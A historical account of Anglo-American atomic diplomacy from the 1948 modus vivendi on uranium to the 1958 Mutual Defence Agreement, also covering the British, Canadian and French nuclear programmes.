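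The Combined Policy Committee met on 10 December. Lovett proposed separate groups of specialists on information and raw materials, and spoke of restoring the close association of the past. Sir Gordon Munro, a British member, asked what would happen to the wartime agreements. Lovett said it would be best to set them aside, except where they were still useful, and not to get "bogged down" in interpreting controversial texts. That suited the Americans, because Britain's complaint rested on those agreements.

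According to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), the British had come with Cabinet orders not to ship "a single pound" of their uranium stock. The Americans told them that no part of the Western world could feel secure if an ore shortage held back American bomb production. Halfway through the talks, the British went home to consult ministers and returned ready to release the uranium. The Canadians sat on the British side of the table, but Lovett had learned that they spoke in favor of the American position in London. As in 1946, Britain could not count on Canada's support against the United States.

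The partners concluded the *modus vivendi* on 7 January 1948. It changed their relations as follows:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New ore from the Congo | Equal division between Britain and the United States | All to the United States for two years |
| Ore already in Britain, or on its way | Britain holds about 3,250 long tons | Britain keeps a minimum for its operations, and the United States gets the excess and a further 250 tons that were on their way to Britain |
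| Use of the bomb | Each country needs the other's consent | No British right of consent |
| British commercial uses | The American president sets the terms | The restriction lapses with the Quebec Agreement |
| Technical information | The Americans share very little | Exchange in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws permit |

The bargain was mainly about ore, and Britain gave up a great deal of it. It kept enough for its existing projects, which mattered because a British bomb programme was already under way. The right of consent was probably a smaller loss, since it had never been clear that Britain could use it, though Attlee later had to ask Truman for a personal assurance instead. Britain gained from the end of the commercial restriction that Churchill had accepted at Quebec.

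Lovett was delighted. On 21 January he told the Joint Committee that the Americans had achieved more than they might have expected. He described the *modus vivendi* as an informal, interim arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval, and contrasted it with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war. He still preferred not to give each member a copy. But he had consulted the committee before the talks and reported to it afterwards, so no senator could later claim to have known nothing about the bargain, as senators could with the Quebec Agreement.

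### How much information flowed

The nine areas were mostly peripheral to what Britain wanted. They included health and safety and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but not the design of weapons. Lovett assured the Joint Committee that the arrangement was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "We stand to learn more than we give." He had reason to make the concessions sound small to sceptical legislators, but the procedure did give the Americans plenty of control. Bush and James Fisk, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of research, would represent the United States on a permanent subcommittee and would have to judge whether each exchange promoted American security.

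The eighth area was the most promising for Britain. According to a note to State Department minutes of July 1948, it covered the design of natural uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted". This excluded the Hanford reactors, which discharged their heat into a river. But the boundary was unclear because any reactor running on natural uranium also makes plutonium, whether or not its heat is used. The wording would have allowed an American official to tell the British a good deal about reactors in general, or to refuse almost any question on the ground that the answer would help to make plutonium. American scientists were visiting their British counterparts under this heading by the summer of 1948.

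The United States was generally cautious about sharing information. Arneson, writing for his own colleagues several years later, reported that exchange was continuing in the nine areas but that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked because of the McMahon Act. He thought the ore allocations had been satisfactory, with the United States consistently getting most of what was available. Britain's side of the bargain was harder to measure than tons of ore, because it was a framework within which Britain could ask for information.

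### The offer of American bombs

The allocation of Congo ore ran for only two years, so the partners would need a new arrangement by the start of 1950. In 1949 the Truman administration considered a more ambitious one. A special committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, discussed atomic relations with Britain and Canada on 2 March. Truman then raised the question with congressional leaders at Blair House on the evening of 14 July. The State Department files also list meetings with the Joint Committee on 20 and 27 July.

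By the last of these meetings, the administration was reassuring Congress about procedure. Acheson, now Secretary of State, read a statement as the president had instructed, and most members were pleased with it. Senator William Knowland called it a satisfactory *modus vivendi* between the executive and the legislature. He still worried that other members of Congress might try to add a ban on all atomic exchange to a bill on military aid for allies. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows that he wanted to be able to tell them that the president considered himself unable to act without Congress. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson asked the committee not to press for such a firm commitment.

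Two senators objected to the policy itself. Hickenlooper thought the proposals were illegal and that the need for raw materials did not justify them, and he called any plan to give away American secrets "offensive". Eugene Millikin thought the United States "held all the aces" and that its negotiators could easily get what they wanted from the British. Millikin exaggerated, since getting the ore in 1947–48 had taken several weeks and a visit home by the British negotiators. Hickenlooper's remark about raw materials was a bad sign for Britain. The ore shortage had persuaded officials to be flexible about the Act in 1947, but Hickenlooper, a leading member of the Joint Committee, no longer considered it a good enough reason.

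The talks with Britain took place that autumn, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. The Americans wanted a combined programme, with most of the work in North America. They offered to make American bombs available to Britain if it would cut back its own effort. Britain would have had bombs sooner than it could build its own, but only the components that war plans required would be stored there. The rest would stay in the United States and Canada.

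This would have used scarce uranium efficiently and put the factories much farther from Soviet bombers. It would also have left Britain dependent on the country that had cut it off in 1946. The British refused, arguing that a first-class power should not rely on others for such an important weapon. They offered instead to limit their programme, but not give it up, in return for American bombs.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what Britain would have left if the Americans stopped cooperating again. It would still have had its own plants and experts under the British plan, but only whatever components were in the country at the time under the American one. The Americans had reason to dislike the British plan, because they would be supplying bombs to a government that could still make its own and later expand its programme.

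The counter-offer had powerful opponents in Washington, including Hickenlooper, Vandenberg and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission. When the commissioners warned Makins in 1947, Strauss had read out the passage of the Act that required them to report to Congress.

### Fuchs and Maclean

On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, who by then held a senior post in British atomic research. His arrest made it almost impossible to ask Congress for a new exchange with Britain, and the talks ended.

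Fuchs's arrest probably decided when the talks ended, but it is less certain that they would otherwise have succeeded. The two governments had not agreed on how much Britain would build for itself, and determined opponents on the Joint Committee had made their case six months earlier. As with Nunn May in 1946, the exposure of a British spy gave opponents of sharing a much better argument for what they already wanted. Fuchs had learned his most valuable secrets inside an American laboratory, and Moscow already had them, so refusing to share in 1950 could not undo that loss. But the Americans could reasonably ask who had cleared him and whether there were others like him in Britain.

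At least one other Soviet agent had been closer to the ore negotiations than Fuchs ever was. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, belonged to the secretariat of the Combined Policy Committee. He signed the State Department minutes of the meeting on 10 December 1947 that opened the talks on the *modus vivendi*. He fled to Moscow in the spring of 1951.

Maclean could report how much uranium the partners had and how they intended to divide it, which would have helped Soviet analysts estimate how many bombs the United States could make. He was not a scientist and would have been little use as a source on bomb design. His flight deepened American distrust of British security, but it could not have caused the failure of the combined programme, because the talks had ended more than a year before he disappeared.

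### What the ore bought

In exchange for the ore, Britain received enough uranium to keep its own programme going, freedom to use atomic energy in industry, and a modest flow of information. It did not receive the designs of the American plants, which Attlee had asked for in 1946, or anything about weapons.

Britain might have got more by holding on to its uranium until the Americans offered information in return. Lovett told his colleagues in November 1947 that the State Department had been willing to seek a change in the McMahon Act to make exchange easier. But Congress would have had to pass any amendment, and if Britain held out, Vandenberg was more likely to attach conditions to the Marshall Plan than to support the amendment. Britain depended on the United States for economic aid and, increasingly, for its defence, so withholding uranium would have put much larger interests at risk.

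Uranium was also a poor long-term bargaining asset. Britain could ship its stock only once, and in 1948 it gave up its share of new Congo ore for two years, so the stock would not recover. The *modus vivendi* kept the partners' joint buying agency, renamed the Combined Development Agency, and Britain continued to help it find new suppliers. Arneson credits this joint effort with greatly increasing the tonnage available to both countries. Britain needed the ore too, but each new source made its cooperation over the Congo less valuable to the Americans. The Joint Committee came to expect a plentiful supply of uranium. According to Time, it reported that the military could have as many bombs as it considered necessary after several years of preparation, provided that the United States developed both foreign and domestic sources.

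This had not fully happened by the time the talks collapsed. On 8 June 1950, four months after Fuchs's arrest, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to the Secretary of State with concerns about ore allocations, according to minutes in an online archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. So Britain still had some leverage over uranium in 1950, but American officials could no longer offer much for the ore, because few members of Congress would have supported giving Britain more secrets after Fuchs's arrest.

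## What Britain, Canada and France did when excluded

Britain failed to get American weapon designs in exchange for its uranium, and built an atomic bomb and then a hydrogen bomb without them. Canada had uranium, a reactor and trained staff but did not build a weapon. France had never formally belonged to the partnership, although French scientists worked in its Montreal laboratory. France tested a bomb in 1960.

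### The British decision

On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki and almost a year before the McMahon Act, Attlee set up a small committee of ministers to consider the bomb. It was officially named Gen 75, but Attlee called it the Atom Bomb Committee. He kept nuclear weapons off the full cabinet's agenda, so ministers outside the committee may not have known it existed.

In September the committee endorsed an atomic research establishment, which Chadwick, Cockcroft and other British scientists had planned in Washington the previous November and estimated would cost £1.5 million. According to State Department minutes, Lord Halifax told the Combined Policy Committee about the plan. Attlee announced it in Parliament on 29 October. On 18 December the ministers ordered a reactor to make plutonium "with the highest urgency and importance". They postponed a decision on a second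 reactor because skilled labour was scarce.

British scientists had disagreed about whether to use plutonium or uranium-235. Those who had stayed in Britain preferred uranium-235, since Tube Alloys had done much of the early work on gaseous diffusion. Those who had worked in America wanted plutonium because it was the more efficient explosive, although they did not know how to design a production reactor or extract plutonium from its fuel. Britain chose plutonium because it was cheaper. A reactor and chemical plant that produced enough for fifteen bombs a year would cost about £20 million, less than a diffusion plant of equivalent output.

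In October 1946 the ministers also considered a diffusion plant, estimated to cost £30–40 million. Michael Perrin, an official who was there, later recalled that they were about to reject it as too expensive when Bevin arrived late. Bevin said he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any future foreign secretary as Byrnes had just talked to him. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it," he said. The ministers approved the plant.

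Nobody had yet formally decided to make a bomb. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, who now ran the production programme, asked for that decision on 8 January 1947. Attlee took it to a different committee, Gen 163, which had six members and met only once. It did not include Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, or Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, who both belonged to Gen 75. Bevin again argued for going ahead: "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development." The ministers agreed and chose William Penney to design the weapon, though nobody told him until May.

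The Chiefs of Staff recommended in July 1946 that Britain acquire nuclear weapons, and estimated that it would need 200 bombs by 1957. Ministers also feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe again, and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued against acquiring the bomb in a paper for Gen 75. The Foreign Office rejected his view of Soviet intentions and called his ideas "dangerous and misleading rubbish".

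Bevin's arguments suggest that American treatment strengthened the case for a British bomb, but that case already existed. Cherwell had told Bush in 1943 that Britain wanted nuclear weapons after the war, and ministers ordered the first reactor while the Americans were still discussing a new agreement on exchange. Britain would probably have built a bomb even if the exchange had continued, but faster and with fewer mistakes.

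### What the British brought home

Britain's knowledge was best on the weapon itself because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The first British bomb was a plutonium implosion device, like the one dropped on Nagasaki but somewhat more advanced.

The British knew much less about production. They had so little information from Hanford that the engineers had to rely on the Montreal Laboratory, which had designed pilot reactors and done some work on separating plutonium. Christopher Hinton, based at a disused ordnance works at Risley in Lancashire, directed the construction of the factories. They included a uranium metal plant at Springfields, the reactors and plutonium plant at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast, and the diffusion plant at Capenhurst, near Chester.

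Peace made an independent British programme possible. Andrew Brown points out, in a chapter on Anglo-American nuclear cooperation, that in 1942 Britain lacked the steel and the skilled men for even a pilot separation plant. The programme was still a heavy burden on a country short of dollars and engineers. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to learn that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million on it without telling Parliament the sum. By 1954 the programme employed more than 20,000 people.

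One gap in British knowledge concerned graphite, which slowed the neutrons in the Hanford and Windscale reactors. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which distorts the blocks and stores energy in them. This problem had almost shut down Hanford by the spring of 1946, and when Portal visited the United States that May, Groves advised him not to build a reactor. The warning was useful, but it didn't include the data the British needed to deal with the problem. In October 1957 operators at Windscale heated one of the reactors to release the stored energy, and the core caught fire. American data might have helped, but Hanford's reactors were cooled by water and Windscale's by air, so the British would still have had to do much of the research themselves.

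Britain also lacked a place to test. It asked in 1949 to use the American site in the Pacific, and the Americans refused in October 1950. British and Canadian officials assessed seven sites in Canada. The most promising was Churchill, Manitoba, but the water there was too shallow for ships to get close to shore. Attlee then turned to Australia, which agreed in May 1951 to let Britain use the uninhabited Montebello Islands off its north-west coast.

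On 3 October 1952 Penney's team exploded the bomb inside the hull of a frigate, HMS *Plym*, anchored 350 metres offshore. The explosion had the force of about 25,000 tons of TNT and left a crater 300 metres across on the seabed. The British chose a ship partly because they feared that an enemy might smuggle a bomb into a port. Although they were working alone, they also wanted something to trade with the Americans, who had no data from such an explosion and might value it.

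Australia received little technical information in return. It had hoped to work with Britain on both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but the *modus vivendi* of 1948, to which it was not a party, cut its scientists off from information they had previously been able to see. British officials refused to share more because they feared damaging their relationship with Washington, even though Britain needed Australian territory and was itself complaining that the United States withheld information from it.

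The test did not give Britain a usable force. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft to carry them until 1955.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 1 November 1952, four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device. In a hydrogen bomb, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate package of fuel until light atoms in it fuse. The energy released can reach megatons, equivalent to millions of tons of TNT. The British, who had just caught up with the American weapons of the late 1940s, were again several years behind.

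Churchill told President Dwight Eisenhower in December 1953 that Britain had no intention of developing a hydrogen bomb, because the air force thought atomic bombs would be enough for most targets. By July 1954 his cabinet had decided to build one. The change owed more to politics than to military need. The head of the navy argued that Britain had to be able to claim membership of the "Allied H-Club". Ministers hoped the weapon would give them influence over American policy, and worried that a ban on testing, then under discussion, would leave Britain permanently inferior.

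Los Alamos was much less help this time. Fuchs and another member of the British Mission, Egon Bretscher, had attended a conference there on hydrogen weapons in April 1946, but the design discussed did not work. Penney's staff at Aldermaston, the weapons laboratory in Berkshire, had to find the two-stage design themselves. They began with three stages, which they named Tom, Dick and Harry, and were unsure how many stages a bomb needed.

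The British learned a good deal from Soviet tests. Under the *modus vivendi*, the Americans passed on some findings from the debris of the Soviet explosion of August 1953. Debris from a Soviet test in November 1955 contained uranium-233, which Soviet scientists had added to track how the uranium in different parts of the bomb behaved. The British worked out from this that the device had two stages. By April 1956 they had dropped Harry and had their own two-stage design. Detecting distant explosions had seemed one of the less important areas of exchange in 1948, but it gave the British evidence about a weapon that American law forbade anyone to describe to them.

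The team tested its designs in the central Pacific, in a series called Grapple.

| Date | Test | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | Grapple 1 | About 300 kilotons | A two-stage bomb that fell far short of its intended yield |
| 31 May 1957 | Grapple 2 | 720–800 kilotons | In effect a very large fission bomb |
| 19 June 1957 | Grapple 3 | No more than 300 kilotons | A modified version of the first design, which did no better |
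| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 megatons | The first successful British hydrogen bomb; designers expected 1 megaton |
| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | About 3 megatons | A more efficient design, with much of the energy from fusion |
| August–September 1958 | Grapple Z, four tests | Up to about 1 megaton | Smaller and lighter designs |

The government described the first test as a successful thermonuclear explosion and let the public believe that the second was a hydrogen bomb. It probably did not deceive the American observers. After the summer's disappointing results, Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, asked whether Britain needed to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, since the large fission bomb met most military requirements. William Cook, who ran the hydrogen bomb work under Penney, replied that large fission bombs wasted expensive material, could not yield more than a megaton, and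 would not fit on missiles or smaller aircraft. Sandys was not convinced but allowed more tests.

For Grapple X, the designers cut the second stage from fourteen layers to three and used a more powerful fission bomb as the trigger. They completed the calculations on an IBM 704 computer, which they were able to buy from an American company even though American law forbade telling the British how a hydrogen bomb worked.

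Britain's first atomic bomb came seven years after the first American one, and its first hydrogen bomb came five years after the American equivalent. Britain had narrowed the gap a little without help on design, but it could not afford to develop as many types of weapon as the United States.

### Canada: material without weapons

Canada was in some ways better placed than Britain in 1945. It had its own uranium mine, and its industry had escaped bombing. It also had some experience with reactors before the British arrived. Nuclear Heritage's *The Establishment of the Montreal Laboratories and the Evolution to Chalk River* describes how George Laurence, a physicist at the National Research Council in Ottawa, tried to build a reactor in 1940, working mostly at weekends. Bernice Sargent of Queen's University helped him from early 1941. They stacked paper bags of uranium oxide and carbon into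 a sphere about 140 centimetres across, but they were unsure how pure either material was, and impurities absorb the neutrons a chain reaction needs.

The first reactor outside the United States, a small one at Chalk River, began operating on 5 September 1945. A much larger one, NRX, followed in 1947. It ran on natural uranium and heavy water, so it made plutonium. University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* reports that Chalk River extracted plutonium by a method developed at the Montreal Laboratory. Canada therefore had every important part of a plutonium programme except a factory large enough for regular bomb production and a team to design the weapon.

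C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister on the Combined Policy Committee, told parliament in December 1945 that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs. There was little debate, and no committee like Britain's Gen 163 considered whether to build one.

Canadian leaders did not expect to fight a major war without the United States. A Soviet attack on Canada would threaten American cities too, so Canadians could rely on American protection more confidently than the British, who had fought Germany for more than two years before the United States entered the war. Canadian ministers also did not share Bevin's concern with remaining a great power. A bomb would have taken money and engineers from civilian reactors, in which Canada hoped to lead, and complicated relations with the United States, its largest customer.

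The Americans bought Canadian uranium for their weapons programme. Mining expanded from Great Bear Lake to northern Saskatchewan and Ontario, and by 1959 uranium was Canada's most valuable mineral export. Canada also sold the United States plutonium from Chalk River's used fuel, and the income helped pay for another reactor there. In 1965 Prime Minister Lester Pearson, who had attended the Combined Policy Committee as ambassador, restricted new uranium exports to peaceful purposes.

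Canada declined to build a bomb but supplied material for American ones, and from 1963 to 1984 its forces had American nuclear weapons under American custody. The McMahon Act had little to do with Canada's decision not to build a bomb, because Canadian ministers had not asked for the weapon designs that the Act denied them.

### The Halban affair

France's claim on the partnership dated from 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris patented several ways of getting energy from uranium. They assigned the rights to a French state research body. When Germany invaded in 1940, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski took the team's heavy water and papers to England. Joliot-Curie stayed behind but authorised Halban to protect French interests in England.

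Halban used the reactor patents to bargain for France. According to an online encyclopedia's entry on the *Quebec Agreement*, Britain secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for free use of the patents. The Americans found out in 1944 and objected that the promise broke the Quebec Agreement's rule on third parties, although Britain had made the promise before the rule existed. Churchill urged Britain to abandon the promise, and it did.

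After the liberation of Paris, Halban visited Joliot. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) reproduces parts of Groves's account from his memoirs. Groves wrote that the British had intended Halban to give Joliot only the barest outline of the work, but that American agents questioned Halban on his return to London and concluded that he had disclosed vital secrets. Halban denied this. Groves had him barred from working, and from leaving North America, for a year.

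Groves complained that Halban had given away information "developed by Americans with American money". This is hard to assess because Groves does not identify the information when he makes this complaint, and the Americans had withheld much of their most valuable work from Montreal. He concedes that some of the information only confirmed what Joliot might already have suspected.

Joliot was angry with Halban for the opposite reason. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Philippe Halban's Interview*, Halban's son says Joliot thought Halban had told the British and Americans too much and failed to defend the French patents. The French had in fact received very little in return for what they brought, though the son exaggerates when he replies that the Americans and the Anglo-French team did not communicate at all.

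In February 1945 Joliot told Sir John Anderson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, that France did not want to press the matter immediately but would have to turn to Russia if the British and Americans never admitted it to full collaboration. Groves thought this gave France far more bargaining power than its patents justified. The threat was plausible because Joliot was a Communist, although that also gave the Americans a reason to refuse him. In the end France neither joined the partnership nor made an atomic alliance with the Soviet Union.

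### The French bomb

France's most valuable asset was a handful of scientists who had contributed to the wartime work. The Nuclear Museum counts five prominent ones: Halban, Kowarski, Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt. Goldschmidt, a chemist, had worked in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. He brought knowledge of plutonium's chemistry back to Canada, along with a few micrograms of its compounds. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys*, which summarises a recent French thesis, reports that Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission, had arranged this, though historians used to treat it as a lucky accident.

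Most of these scientists went home soon after the war, against Groves's wishes, and helped to found the French programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project*. The British had assured Groves in 1945 that Auger would only correct serious French mistakes. This assurance offered almost no protection, because correcting serious mistakes saves a new programme a great deal of time.

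General Charles de Gaulle's government created an atomic energy commission in October 1945 and put Joliot in charge of its scientific work. The Timaru Herald's *French Research* (1945), a short newspaper report from Paris, says the commission was meant to ensure that France "may hold her place in atomic research". Its published aims were scientific and industrial, but the president of the National Defence Committee had a seat on it.

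French progress was slow. Kowarski, who had led the building of the first reactor at Chalk River, started a small one in France in December 1948. The following year, Goldschmidt's team extracted France's first few milligrams of plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Prospectors found uranium in central France, so the joint American and British purchases in the Congo did not stop the programme. The government dismissed Joliot in 1950 over his Communist politics. In 1952 it approved large reactors at Marcoule, in the Rhône valley, that could supply a weapons programme.

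French politicians moved towards a bomb gradually. Pierre Mendès-France's government authorised preparatory studies at the end of 1954. The Suez crisis of 1956, in which American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt, strengthened those who thought France could not rely on its allies. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in April 1958, and de Gaulle confirmed the order when he returned to power. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, with a yield of about 70 kilotons.

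The Americans gave France little help. When Congress relaxed the law in 1958, it reserved the most sensitive weapons information for allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, and France had not yet tested anything. In 1959 the United States agreed to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, and in the 1960s it sold France tanker aircraft that extended the range of its nuclear bombers. At the end of 1962 President John Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms like those he had given Britain, but de Gaulle refused them because he wanted an independent force. Under Richard Nixon in the 1970s, American officials secretly began to advise French weapon designers, often by listening to them describe their plans and indicating which would fail. France had already tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

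### Exclusion and the spread of the bomb

| | Britain | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime contribution | Early theory, the MAUD report, and scientists at Los Alamos and elsewhere | Uranium, heavy water, and the Montreal and Chalk River sites | Reactor patents, heavy water and a few scientists |
| Leverage after 1946 | A share of the Congo uranium | Its own uranium, and later plutonium | Very little, apart from Joliot's threat to turn to Russia |
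| Response | Built atomic and hydrogen bombs | Built civilian reactors and sold material to the United States | Built its own reactors, then a bomb |
| Time from the McMahon Act to its own weapon | Six years | Never built one | Thirteen and a half years |
| Access regained | Weapons exchange from 1958 | Civilian exchange from 1955; limited military information from 1959 | Limited help from 1959; secret advice on weapons from the 1970s |

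Britain and France, the two countries that wanted a bomb, both built one despite being excluded. Canada had uranium and a plutonium-producing reactor before France did, but never built a bomb. Whether each government wanted a bomb therefore explains the outcome better than how much information the Americans withheld.

But exclusion probably caused delay. Britain had to design production plants and work out how to make a hydrogen bomb, though the Americans had already done both. The length of the delay is uncertain, because shortages of labour and money would have slowed a British programme even with American blueprints. The French delay is even harder to attribute to exclusion, because for nearly a decade French governments did not commit to building a weapon.

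The Americans also began withholding information too late for secrecy to work well. By 1946 British scientists had helped to design a bomb and French scientists had handled plutonium. Secrecy was more effective where foreigners had never been admitted, as at Hanford, or where discoveries were made after they had left, as with the hydrogen bomb. Even then, it gave the Americans control for years, not permanently. These three countries are also a poor guide to how secrecy affected states that had no part in the wartime work. Some of those states may have given up, or never started, because they knew so little.

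By cutting Britain off, the United States also lost influence over what Britain built. In 1949 the Americans offered Britain bombs. Britain might have been more likely to accept such an offer in 1945, before it had started its own plants and seen the Americans stop sharing.

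## How sharing was restored, 1951–1958

After 1946 Britain could regain access to American weapons work only if Congress agreed. Congress relaxed the law three times, in 1951, 1954 and 1958. Until the 1958 change, Americans could not legally tell British designers how American bombs worked.

### The first changes to the law

| Date | Step | What it opened to Britain | What it left closed |
|---|---|---|---|
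| October 1951 | Congress amends the McMahon Act | Some data on processing uranium, on reactors and on producing fissile material | Weapon design |
| 30 August 1954 | Eisenhower signs the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The size, weight and effects of weapons, and information for war planning and training | The design of a weapon's nuclear parts |
| 15 June 1955 | The two governments sign an agreement on military atomic information | Exchange of what the 1954 Act allows | As in 1954 |
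| 13 June 1956 | They agree to share submarine reactor technology | Nothing, because Eisenhower withdraws the offer | Submarine reactors |
| 2 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs an amendment to the 1954 Act | Weapon design, some weapon parts and submarine reactors | Complete weapons, except in wartime |
| 3 July 1958 | They sign the Mutual Defence Agreement | Exchange of weapon designs, and one submarine reactor | Non-nuclear weapon parts, until an amendment of May 1959 |

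The 1951 amendment did little for Britain. It came a few months after Maclean's flight to Moscow, and Congress excluded weapon design from it. Britain's first atomic test, a year later, didn't help much either. The Joint Committee saw little benefit to the United States in sharing with a country several years behind.

Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. After the Soviet test of August 1953, he told Congress that the Act was obsolete. In Bermuda that December, he and Churchill discussed giving Britain access to American bombs in wartime, a scheme later called Project E. But British engineers couldn't adapt an aircraft to carry a bomb without knowing the bomb's dimensions and how it would fall, and the McMahon Act restricted that information.

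The 1954 Act and the 1955 agreement now allowed a British officer to learn what an American bomb weighed and how much damage it would do, but not how to build one. This suited the Americans because it prepared British aircraft to use American weapons without helping Britain make its own.

The 1956 offer on submarine reactors went further but failed. Attorney General Herbert Brownell ruled in January that the administration could legally negotiate on the reactors, and in June the two governments reached an agreement that would have saved Britain millions of pounds in research. The Joint Committee disputed whether the 1954 Act allowed it and whether Britain met the security standards of the 1955 agreement. Eisenhower, who faced an election in November, withdrew the offer. The following February he directed the US Navy to let British officers study its submarine programme.

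Eisenhower resented the Joint Committee's power for the rest of his presidency. In 1960, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he said he thought the Atomic Energy Act gave the committee unconstitutional powers. But he hadn't challenged the act in court or defied it, and Britain had his support for five years before it got what it wanted.

### Sputnik and the Washington talks

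Relations were poor at the start of 1957, after Eisenhower had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. Harold Macmillan, who had served alongside Eisenhower in North Africa during the war, became prime minister in January. According to the historian Loayza, he quickly reached out to his old friend. They met in Bermuda in March, where Eisenhower raised the possibility of basing American intermediate-range missiles in Britain. They also discussed exchanging American submarine technology for information about Calder Hall, the British nuclear power station. That trade ran into difficulty in May, when the British insisted that American companies using the Calder Hall technology pay royalties.

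On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans had assumed that superior technology kept them safe, and the Soviet Union was now plainly ahead in at least one field.

According to the Office of the Historian, Lewis Strauss, by now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited Macmillan on 9 October, and Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower and to John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, the next day. Macmillan urged the two countries to pool their resources. Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, had suggested the letter. A month later Strauss's assistant, Everett Holles, credited Strauss with Macmillan's subsequent visit, in a letter published in Holles and Downs (2015). Holles had been in London with Strauss, but he was also paid to make Strauss look good. If Holles was right, Strauss helped to start the talks that restored the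 exchange, although in 1949 he had opposed giving Britain American bombs.

A reactor at Windscale caught fire on the day Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower. Macmillan feared that a full account of the fire would give members of Congress who opposed sharing an argument against trusting Britain with secrets, so he had spare copies of the official report destroyed and ordered the printers to break up the type used to print it.

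Eisenhower agreed to meet. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, which reached the president on 16 October, Macmillan proposed announcing the talks openly. He had considered disguising the trip as a lecture or the award of a university degree, but decided that any such cover would be "pretty transparent".

Eisenhower and Dulles made the most important decision on 22 October, before Macmillan arrived. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, they agreed to announce that they would ask Congress to change the law. Dulles warned that British aims differed from American ones. The British wanted to stress a special relationship with the United States, while he wanted to show an interest in all the allies, who increasingly depended on nuclear weapons but had little part in decisions about them. Eisenhower asked whether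 they could point out that only the United States and Britain, among the allies, made atomic weapons, but Dulles preferred not to dwell on that.

The talks ran from 23 to 25 October, as the records in the U.S. State Department's *The Washington Talks, October 1957* show. Halfway through, the two leaders told their officials to start pooling atomic and rocket resources, according to The Harvard Crimson's *America Britain to Pool Atomic Rocket* (1957). They set up two study groups. Sir Richard Powell of the Ministry of Defence and Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, would study how to deploy the missiles faster. Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, would study the exchange of nuclear information.

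Even then, Eisenhower didn't offer to share everything. Dulles noted on 24 October that the president had told Macmillan about four applications of atomic energy so secret that very few people in the American government knew of them. The United States would not pool these until it was satisfied that the Soviets already knew about them, as Eisenhower thought they did in about two cases. Macmillan accepted this. The condition was odd for an alliance, since Britain would learn these secrets only after its enemy had, but it was at least explicit, whereas Roosevelt's promises of "full" collaboration had not listed any exceptions.

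At their final meeting, the leaders initialled a secret memorandum of understanding. Eisenhower followed Dulles's approach and wanted ambassadors to tell other allied governments that the closer cooperation would benefit them all, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, White House, Washington, October 25, 1957*.

### Congress and "substantial progress"

The British wanted a new law to give them the details they would need to carry American weapons on British bombers and fit American warheads to Blue Streak, a missile they were developing. These included fusing, firing sequences and safety features. American warheads would save Britain a lot of money, and might let it stop testing if other countries agreed to stop too.

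The Americans had not agreed on what to provide. Strauss doubted that the Joint Committee would accept a plan to share hydrogen bomb secrets with the British. He advised drafting the amendments vaguely enough to give the president the authority he needed without provoking the committee.

Eisenhower won over the committee's chairman, Carl Durham, and met congressional leaders on 3 December. He asked for more freedom to cooperate with all NATO members, not only Britain. Senator Clinton Anderson opposed him but attracted little support. Strauss sent the draft amendments to Durham on 27 January 1958, and a subcommittee under Senator John Pastore held hearings on the last three days of the month. Its members sharply questioned Quarles and General Herbert Loper, the Pentagon's atomic energy adviser, about whether sharing would encourage more countries to build bombs.

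Congress answered that worry by narrowing the bill. *Public Law 85-479* (1958) allowed the transfer of nuclear material for weapons only to a nation that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only if the transfer was necessary to improve that nation's ability to design or make them. Congress set the same test for sharing sensitive information about weapon design and for transferring the non-nuclear parts of weapons. The president also had to determine that each arrangement would promote American security without unreasonable risk.

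The law didn't name Britain, but only Britain qualified. The Joint Committee explained in its report that a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons with its own laboratories, factories and test site, and that testing a few bombs would not be enough. The law was nearly the reverse of the policy of 1946, when Congress had treated every foreign country alike. It also gave allies an awkward incentive to build a bomb without American help in order to qualify for that help. France could reasonably have read the law this way, though it was already preparing a test for its own reasons.

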